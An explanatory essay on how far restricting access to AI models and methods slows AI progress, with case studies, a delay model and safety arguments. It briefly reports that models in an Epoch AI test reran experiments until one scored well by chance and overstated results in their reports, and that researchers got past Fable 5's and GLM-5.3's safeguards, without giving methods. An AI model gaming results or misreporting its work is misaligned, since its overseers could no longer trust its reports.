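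Howard's conclusion does not follow, because a company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The rule would then bind the new leader, but a third company could overtake it in the same way. His proposal would narrow the gap between companies, which would address the concern about concentrated power, but it would also speed up the developers Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic's policy could slow the companies behind it but did nothing to slow Anthropic, so it could reduce the number of companies near the frontier without delaying the frontier. Which policy is better depends partly on whether the greater danger is one company's lead or many companies with weaker safeguards.

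*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, defends the restriction but calls the initial secrecy a serious mistake. It argues that a company may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motives are partly commercial. This argument supports Anthropic's right to set the limits but does not show whether they slow anyone down.

### The order of 12 June

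At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

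A report by researchers at Amazon led to the withdrawal. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this exposed no special capability, because weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

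The withdrawal is useful as a natural experiment because neither Anthropic nor its customers chose it, and because it removed a tool without changing anyone's skills or projects. But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to reorganise their work around it, and they still had Opus 4.8. AI research projects often take months, so an interruption of less than three weeks might not be visible in published papers even if it caused delays.

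### What users did without Fable 5

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured how the withdrawal affected developers on GitHub. Developers on GitHub propose changes to a project as pull requests, which the project's owners merge if they accept them. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line that names the model it used, so Hua could identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

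Before the withdrawal, 82.3 per cent of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5. During it, 0.9 per cent did and 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8, so most of these developers had switched to another model from the same company. Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, but the switch hardly affected the share of their pull requests that projects accepted. Using difference-in-differences, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers also did not slow down, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 after it.

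This is good evidence that losing the model did not disrupt routine coding, but the merge rate could not have detected much else. Before Fable 5's release, these developers already had 92.7 per cent of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about seven points. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, developers had merged 95 per cent of their own pull requests, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a programmer was satisfied with a change, but is weak evidence of how difficult or valuable it was. Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades between Claude models and found no rise in merge rates after them either. Better models may make little difference to everyday programming, or the merge rate may be too crude to detect it.

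After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9 per cent of the group's pull requests named it. Anthropic had limited how much of a subscription customers could use on it and planned to charge separately for it from 8 July, which may explain why use recovered slowly.

Some customers went to other companies. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), a blog analysis, tracked the text sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. The blog reports that the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7 per cent over the same period, although its daily figures imply a starting share of 1 or 2 per cent.

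The blog attributes much of this change to the withdrawal, but GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June with open weights and at a tenth of Fable 5's price, would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1 per cent in the week before Fable 5 launched, so about half of the fall only reversed the gain from the launch. OpenRouter's customers can also change models more easily than most users can.

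Losing every coding tool would probably have hurt much more than losing the best one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared Microsoft engineers who took up Anthropic's or GitHub's coding tool in January with colleagues who used neither. The adopters merged more code than expected, and the gain lasted until the data ended in late April. The engineers chose whether to adopt a tool, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that programmers depend more on having such a tool than on having a particular model.

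### How much AI development depends on the model

Writing software is only part of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which Epoch AI asked models to do a whole research project. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours, and no internet access, to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper describing that method.

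Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated the results. A researcher would have had to check everything, which reduces the time such a tool saves.

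Owen and Bye also tested whether already knowing the method helped. The training data of two newer models probably included the paper, and in a separate experiment Fable 5 was given its text. None of these models matched the original result. They had trouble carrying out the method even when it was no secret, so publishing a method would not be enough for a rival's AI to reproduce it unaided. But Owen and Bye tested only one method and one kind of task, and they note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

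Fable 5 did much better when a computer could score every attempt. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. The table compares Fable 5 with some possible substitutes.

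| Model | Available during the withdrawal? | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end of its best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 16% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | From mid-June | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 8% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | No, released in July | 24% | 52% |

The 24-hour column is the fairer comparison, because Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and Opus 4.8's lasted three. On that measure, a researcher whom Anthropic's filter moved to Opus 4.8 would have had a tool that made about 40 per cent as much progress in a day. Results varied a great deal between runs, and Prime Intellect doubts whether tricks found on so small a model would work on a large one. Still, the gap is far wider than any Hua found in ordinary coding. Losing the best model may therefore matter more for experiments on training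 methods than for routine software. Those experiments are also closer to the work that Anthropic wanted to limit.

These tests measure what a model can do alone, but most researchers use it as an assistant. Anthropic's experience gives a rough upper limit on how much that helps. In June it reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If AI less than doubles a developer's speed, losing all AI tools would cut that speed by less than half. The limits only substituted a weaker model for some requests, so they should have slowed rivals by much less than that, provided that rivals gain no more from AI than Anthropic does.

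The limits would also affect rivals differently. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, so they do not need Claude for this. Developers who obeyed Anthropic's terms were already not using Claude to build competing models. The limits would matter most to developers who had been breaking those terms, including Chinese companies, whose staff bought access through resellers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the *South China Morning Post* that such developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their work with Anthropic's latest model. His judgement is about access and does not establish that their models came out any later.

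Nobody appears to have measured how either the limits or the withdrawal affected rivals. Hua's study comes closest, but it covers public code by all kinds of developers, not the private work of AI companies. Anthropic knows which organisations its filter stopped, but only those organisations know what they did next.

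## How much delay the evidence implies for AI progress

Nobody has measured how much secrecy has slowed AI development as a whole, so an estimate has to be based on studies of particular cases that measured the effect on later work. Where a study measured the gain from opening access, the table converts it into the loss while access was restricted.

| Case | What was withheld, and from whom | How long | What was counted | Effect of withholding | Strength of the design |
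|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | Free use of the data, from anyone who would not accept the terms | Up to 2 years | Papers, links to traits, diagnostic tests | 12 to 28% fewer | Fairly strong: release order looks close to random |
| Patents on human genes | Legal right to use a public sequence, from everyone but the owner | Life of the patent | Scientific work and commercial investment | About zero | Strong: examiners differ in leniency |
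| Patents on published findings | Legal right to use a public finding, from everyone but the owner | From the grant onward | Citations | 9 to 17% fewer | Moderate |
| Patents that courts upheld | Legal right to use an invention, from rival inventors | Rest of the patent's life | Later patents by others | About a third fewer | Strong: judges assigned at random, but only for disputed patents |
| DuPont's mice | Free use of mice, from academics | Until 1998 or 1999 | Citations | 23% fewer | Fairly strong |
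| Cell cultures | Reliable supply, from other laboratories | Until a public repository took them | Citations | 36 to 57% fewer | Moderate: 108 papers, and no secrecy involved |
| US secrecy orders | Whole inventions, from all but the government and trusted firms | Months to 5 years | Chance of any citation | 13 points lower for firms without contracts | Moderate |
| First World War and boycott | Enemy research, from scientists on the other side | 1914 to 1926 | Papers in leading journals | About a third fewer for US biochemists | Moderate: lost journals and lost contact overlap |
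| Patent applications before the 1999 law | Text of the application, from rival inventors | 18 to 24 months longer | Citations over ten years | 13% fewer | Fairly strong: same inventions filed in Europe |
| MathWorks contests | Leading code, from other contestants | 2 days | Records | 57% fewer | Weak on size |
| TopCoder experiment | Rivals' code, from other contestants | 2 weeks | Best score; submissions | Best score 29% lower; three times as many submissions | Random assignment, but one contest per group |
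| LLaMA | Weights, from researchers outside Meta | Until early 2023 | Changes to public code | 27% fewer | Weak: the whole field was expanding |
| Claude Fable 5 | Use of a hosted model, from all customers | 18 days | Share of code changes accepted | None detected | Moderate for routine coding only |

Restricting access usually reduced follow-on work, and most of the reductions were between 10 and 35 per cent. People lost most when they needed one particular thing and had neither a substitute nor the money and contacts to get round the restriction. Small firms and newcomers lost out in several cases, but wartime contractors, who could show secret inventions to trusted partners, had no detectable loss.

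Most of the exceptions can be explained. Anyone could read a patented gene sequence, and programmers who lost Fable 5 had another good model available. The largest losses come from cell cultures, which gained a catalogue and a dependable supplier as well as wider access, and from contests whose entrants could not see even their own scores on the first day. TopCoder is harder to explain, because secrecy there worsened the best result but drew in more effort. The two studies with the strongest designs also disagree. Both relied on largely random assignment, of judges to disputed patents in one and of examiners to gene patents in the other, but the first found a loss of a third and the second found almost none.

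Most of these figures cover only work on whatever was restricted. People who avoided it may have worked on something else, so the loss to a whole field was probably smaller. The studies of wartime science and of LLaMA come closer to measuring total output, because they counted all of a person's papers in leading journals or changes to public code. Both found losses of roughly 30 per cent, but the war cut off far more than any one company can withhold, and the LLaMA estimate is weak.

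### From lost research to lost time

A simple formula turns a fall in research into a delay. Over a period of T months,

delay ≈ T × *a* × *e* × *s* × *d*.

Here *a* is the share of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more computing power, and *e* is the research elasticity. *s* is the share of relevant research done by the people who lose access, and *d* is the fraction by which their follow-on work falls. The delay is how much later the frontier reaches the level it would otherwise have reached at the end of the period.

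If outsiders do a fifth of the research (*s* = 0.2) and secrecy cuts their work by 30 per cent (*d* = 0.3), total research falls by 6 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, methods then improve 3 per cent more slowly. If methods account for half of progress (*a* = 0.5), AI as a whole advances 1.5 per cent more slowly, which over 24 months is a delay of 0.36 months, or about 11 days. If *e* is 1, the delay is 0.72 months, or about 22 days.

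All four inputs are assumptions. The value of *d* comes from the upper part of the table's range because closed weights and secret recipes restrict people more tightly than Celera's contract did, although substitutes are a reason to choose a lower value. Economists and AI researchers have published estimates relevant to *a* and *e*, but nobody seems to have measured *s*.

### How much progress comes from better methods

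Researchers usually define better methods by the computing power they save. If a new technique lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computing power, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Multiplying the efficiency by the computing power actually used gives the effective computing power, so if efficiency grows by a factor *A* each year and training computing power by a factor *C*, the share due to methods is

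*a* = ln *A* / (ln *A* + ln *C*).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of how fast efficiency grows. One is threefold a year and another is tenfold. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If *C* is 4.5, the lower estimate gives *a* = 0.42 and the higher one gives *a* = 0.60.

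The uncertainty is larger than those two figures suggest. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that growth is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, which would put *a* anywhere between 0.32 and 0.72. Ho also admits that one of his papers treated every laboratory as having equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false, and that correcting this might make the estimated growth much slower. A calculation that makes this assumption cannot measure how much laboratories gain from their secrets.

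Recent evidence points to a higher share for algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see figures that outsiders have to guess. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent, with the rest coming from computing power and spending on data. If training runs have almost stopped growing, the formula gives a high value of *a* even for modest gains in efficiency. If better methods raised efficiency 10 times a year and computing power grew 1.5 times, *a* would be 0.85.

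But some of this share doesn't depend on research that secrecy could discourage. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, and companies buy a great deal of that. Another part comes from running old ideas at larger scale. In a 2025 study that he describes, the transformer needed about a sixth of the computing power of an older design in small training runs and a twenty-sixth in runs thirty times as large. Extrapolated to the largest runs, the gain exceeded 20,000-fold, and most of it came from the move to the transformer and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data.

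The study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, so its total is very uncertain. If the total is roughly right, a few ideas matter enormously, and ordinary research projects matter less than the measured rate of progress implies. Because the delay formula treats every project as equally valuable, it would greatly underestimate the delay from hiding an idea as important as the transformer and slightly overestimate the delay from hiding most others.

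### How strongly progress responds to research

Doubling the number of researchers normally less than doubles the pace of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the elasticity that measures this effect, *e*, the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Published values of *e* range widely.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, uses a value of about 0.4 for research labour, based on the record of Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data. It multiplies this by 0.35 to allow for the weak link between money and additional researchers, which gives 0.14 for research spending. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fitted five decades of AI research and found an elasticity of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing resources. The model in Tadepalli's *R&D compute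 explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research computing power.

The 0.14 is too low for this purpose, because it measures the effect of an extra dollar, while secrecy reduces the work of people already in the field. For labour alone, the other estimates fall between 0.4 and 0.8. If outsiders also leave their chips idle or use them for something else, labour and compute fall together and *e* could approach 1. The range of 0.5 to 1 in the worked example is therefore reasonable, although a value of 0.4 would lower the first figure to 0.29 months.

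Cunningham and colleagues put the "return to research" at about 1, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency (threefold a year) by the growth of research effort (also about threefold). This number is easy to mistake for *e*, but it is a long-run figure that also reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

Their figures imply that the delay from cutting off outsiders would eventually stop growing. If research effort triples every year, reducing it by 6 per cent at every date is equivalent to running about three weeks late. Methods would then never fall more than about three weeks behind, however long the secrecy lasted. With half of progress coming from methods, AI as a whole would be delayed by at most about ten days. For a two-year restriction, solving the model gives a delay of 0.23 months if *e* is 0.5 and 0.30 months if it is 1, so the simple formula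 overstates the delay by between one and a half and two and a half times.

This refinement depends on uncertain estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research effort and computing power grew together throughout the period, so gains credited to research may have come from more computing power. If so, all the delays in this range are too long.

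### Who counts as an outsider

Most AI researchers work outside the leading companies, so *s* would be well above 0.2 if measured by headcount, but their share of computing power would be very small. Which measure is better depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily research staff and computing power can replace each other. In their first model, the companies shifted strongly toward chips as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one can readily replace the other. Their second model measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models.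 Those experiments became more expensive, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second model is right, extra staff would add nothing without more large experiments.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort the second model in particular.

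If the first model is right, a university group with good ideas and a few chips can advance the frontier, and *s* should be closer to the group's share of people in the field. If the second is right, the group's ideas matter only when a company with enough computing power tests them, and *s* is small. The table shows how much each assumption changes the result over 24 months.

| Assumptions | Delay if *e* = 0.5 | Delay if *e* = 1 |
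|---|---|---|
| Worked example (*a* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3) | 0.36 months | 0.72 months |
| Methods matter more (*a* = 0.8) | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Outsiders do little (*s* = 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Outsiders do half (*s* = 0.5) | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Most projects have substitutes (*d* = 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Loss as large as in the MathWorks contests (*d* = 0.57) | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| All low (*a* = 0.3, *s* = 0.05, *d* = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
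| All high (*a* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5, *d* = 0.57) | 2.74 | 5.47 |

The delay exceeds two months only if several assumptions are all at the top of their ranges. The bottom row is hard to believe because it assumes that outsiders do half of all useful research and depend on withheld material as heavily as a contestant depends on the leading program. A delay of a few days to a month is much more likely.

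### Laboratories that hide methods from one another

The leading developers, which do far more of the research, also lose access to each other's work. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

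Suppose that *N* laboratories of equal size do all the research, and that a share *k* of each one's ideas reaches the others. Each laboratory can then use its own ideas and a fraction *k* of everybody else's, so its methods improve at

[(1 + *k*(*N* − 1)) / *N*]^*e*

of the speed under full sharing. With four laboratories, no sharing and *e* = 0.5, each has a quarter of the ideas and moves at √0.25, or half speed. If half of the rivals' ideas get out, each laboratory can use 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 of the total, and the speed is √0.625, or about 79 per cent.

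| Share of rivals' ideas that gets out | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| A quarter | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| None | 71% | 50% | 25% |

If half of AI progress comes from methods, and methods advance at 79 per cent of the speed they would with full sharing, AI as a whole advances about 10 per cent more slowly, a delay of about 2.5 months over two years. With no sharing, the delay would be 6 months. Secrecy between leading developers could therefore slow progress several times as much as the loss of outsiders' work.

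Secrecy has probably already caused most of that delay. The companies had largely stopped publishing complete recipes by 2024, and their ideas now escape mainly through routes they do not control, such as departing staff, published scores and distillation. Suppose that half of all ideas escape, four fifths of them by those routes and the rest through papers. If the companies stopped publishing entirely, the speed would fall from 79 to 74 per cent of the maximum, which over two years would set AI back by about 0.6 months more. Each additional hidden idea causes slightly more delay than the one before, because losing an idea slows a company more when it has few others from outside, but there are not many left to hide.

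The model also assumes that an idea is either shared or lost, whereas rivals usually develop it later. They matched OpenAI's o1 in roughly four to eight months. If every idea from a rival arrives six months late, and three quarters of all ideas come from rivals, each laboratory's methods are about four and a half months behind where they would be with full sharing, and AI as a whole is a little over two months behind. The lag would stay the same from year to year unless ideas took longer to reach rivals, so tighter security would slow rivals further only if it closed the routes by which ideas already escape.

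The model assumes for simplicity that all laboratories do equal amounts of research. If they don't, secrecy gives an advantage to whoever already does the most. With no sharing and *e* = 0.5, a laboratory that does 40 per cent of all research progresses at 63 per cent of full speed, while one that does 10 per cent progresses at 32 per cent.

Developers behind the frontier take more of their methods from others, so secrecy can slow them more. If the leading laboratories do 80 per cent of the research such a developer relies on, and half of that never reaches it, the developer has 60 per cent of the ideas it could have had. After two years it is 2.7 months behind where it would otherwise have been if *e* is 0.5, and 4.8 months behind if *e* is 1. The open-closed lag of three to nine months is about as long, although it is partly due to shortages of computing power.

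Some evidence suggests that followers lose less than this. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. It found that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, halving every two to three months. At those rates, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's computing power, roughly Moonshot's position when it followed GPT-5, would catch up in seven to ten months. Distillation probably accounts for some of this speed. Secrecy has evidently not stopped followers from obtaining good methods or finding their own.

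### Whether openness would cut the money for research

The calculations so far hold research spending fixed. But a company that gives away its weights or methods may earn less and have less to spend on its next model. If so, openness would help everyone build on today's models but would slow progress at the frontier.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats the decision to release an AI model's weights as a trade-off between faster improvement through outside contributions and immediate revenue from selling access. Small companies with few products of their own prefer the revenue, and very large ones gain little from outsiders because they already have enough staff, so companies in between are the most likely to release weights. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 per cent less likely than others to release weights, although big technology companies were about 20 per cent more likely to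 do so than other for-profit developers. Habibi's model also predicts that a company far ahead of its open rivals may want to make the open ecosystem less efficient.

A small cut in funding would cancel the frontier's gain from outsiders. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold, effective computing power grows about 13.5-fold. A developer whose training budget fell by 20 per cent would then reach any given level of effective computing power about a month later. Restoring access for outsiders would save 0.36 to 0.72 months over two years, so a cut of between 8 and 14 per cent would cancel that gain. A smaller cut would be enough if the developer also had to run fewer experiments. Sharing methods among the leading laboratories would save more, about 2.5 months in the example where half of ideas escape, and a cut of roughly 40 per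 cent would cancel that.

One reply is that sales do not yet pay for most of this research. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investors finance most of the laboratories' spending. But this only partly weakens the argument, because investors hope for later profits and might invest less if a developer could not keep its advantages.

Companies also release weights by choice, presumably because they expect to gain. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what openness is worth to a developer. They found that immediate benefits covered less than half of the costs, and concluded that developers expect to recover the rest later, as outsiders adapt the model and the developer learns from their work. But they infer this long-run value by assuming that companies choose the right degree of openness, so a company that had misjudged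 the costs would appear to have excellent prospects. They also cite theoretical work in which spillovers to rivals reduce investment.

The historical cases are somewhat reassuring. Companies in fields with long publication delays spent more on research after the 1999 law forced earlier disclosure, and biologists kept creating engineered mice after DuPont's restrictions ended. Habibi recalls that rival iron-makers in nineteenth-century Cleveland, England, freely shared improvements to their blast furnaces. But no company in these cases gave up its main source of income. The 1999 law left inventors with their patents, whereas a developer that publishes its best weights lets any hosting company compete for its customers.

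The evidence cannot establish whether releasing weights speeds up or slows down progress at the frontier, because the gain from outsiders is small and a moderate loss of funding would outweigh it. Exchanging methods among the leaders is more likely to speed them up, provided that each receives about as much as it gives. Developers behind the frontier gain from openness in either case, at least until the leaders can no longer afford to build models worth copying.

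### When AI does more of the research

If AI tools multiply the output of the leading laboratories faster than everybody else's, outsiders' share of research is falling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by one measure, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the estimate includes other companies' models.

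Others read the same findings differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress from its earlier peak. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more research computing power when its researchers become more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

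If AI multiplies research inside the laboratories by *m* relative to research outside, the outsiders' share becomes

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*).

Outsiders' share falls from 0.2 to 0.11 when *m* is 2 and to 0.06 when *m* is 4. If *e* is 0.5, the delay from cutting off outsiders falls in proportion, from 0.36 months to 0.20 and then 0.11. The drop depends on the difference between the two groups, so outsiders who can pay for the same models keep most of their share. Limits like those on Fable 5, or strong models that a company keeps for itself, would raise *m*. The value of *m* is unknown, partly because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the laboratories spend on running AI for research.

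A shorter delay may not mean a smaller loss. If AI is also advancing twice as fast, 0.20 months contains as much progress as 0.40 months did before, slightly more than the original 0.36. Halving the outsiders' share and doubling the pace almost cancel out.

The delay might also keep growing instead of levelling off. In the earlier calculation it levels off because more people and chips enter research from outside, and their growth makes up for what secrecy removes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity by about 9 per cent. If the figure were 15 per cent, progress would accelerate without any more people or chips. Above that, today's methods would determine how much research AI could do tomorrow, and losing 6 per cent of research would cause a delay that grew in proportion to how long the secrecy lasted,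 as in the simple formula.

The effect of AI agents on secrecy between laboratories is less clear. Thousands of agents at each company may run the same failed experiments as agents at other companies, which wastes more computing power than duplicated human work does. They may also become good enough to work out a rival's method from its published scores, which would raise the share of ideas that gets out. The agents that Epoch AI tested could not yet do this, since they failed to reproduce a training method even when given the paper.

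## Whether secrecy can serve AI safety

Shutting outsiders out of AI research probably delays the field by a few days to a month, which is a small gain for anyone who wants to slow AI down. People also defend secrecy as a way to keep a dangerous model from criminals and hostile governments until defenders have prepared, or to give a developer enough of a lead to stop and work on safety without falling behind. These aims can conflict. A company that hides its methods may hold a follower back by months and lose little speed itself, which lengthens its lead but barely slows the frontier.

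### Slowing the frontier

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, written when most leading laboratories still published their work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) reasoned that sharing code and ideas would probably speed up progress and leave less time to learn how to control very advanced AI. Openness could also tilt research away from safety, because safety researchers would share most of their work in any case and further openness would mainly help everyone else. But Bostrom expected the effect on speed to be modest, which agrees with the delay estimates, and gave it little weight.

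Developers can also slow down directly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

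The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026) thinks is slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. This is compatible with Amodei's figure of six weeks, which is how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals. The frontier loses much less because research continues during the delay, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and the later training run can use the results. The delay slows the frontier little for what Anthropic gives up, but Amodei's main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

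Anthropic also announced an experiment that would affect speed more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project expects from both waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

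| Wait before each new model joins research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays can exceed a single wait because each new model brings another wait. They remain fairly short because researchers keep using the best model already in use in the meantime, and it is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from one model of events that have not happened, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide.

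On these estimates, a 14-day wait would slow AI by about as much as cutting off outsiders for two years, and a 60-day wait by several times as much. Both slowdowns would be far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are necessary and would probably require an agreement with China.

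Secrecy could make an agreement to limit AI research harder to reach. Governments cannot enforce a limit on research they cannot observe, and Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would let them see when to intervene. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's, and calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. A company could be open with these evaluators and still hide its methods from competitors.

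### Buying time for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with trusted defenders through Project Glasswing to give them a head start. Anthropic describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

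The head start lasted five months at most. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had found that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks. Zhipu had added safeguards and delayed publishing the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In Anthropic's simulated tests, however, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells a competing product, so an independent test of the safeguards would be more convincing.

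The limited release did some good by uncovering the 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that total does not show how many had been fixed when GLM-5.3 arrived. Finding a flaw protects users only after they install the fix.

### The dispute between Amodei and Huang

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of keeping advanced models closed for safety. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The argument became a public fight in July 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Huang said the US should embrace such models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two days later, in his first post on X, he shared an open letter from 25 companies and other organisations (Lichtenberg, 2026).

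Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. It also considers closed models risky, because outsiders may not notice when one fails and because a few companies become single points of failure for everyone who depends on them. Open weights, it argues, let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

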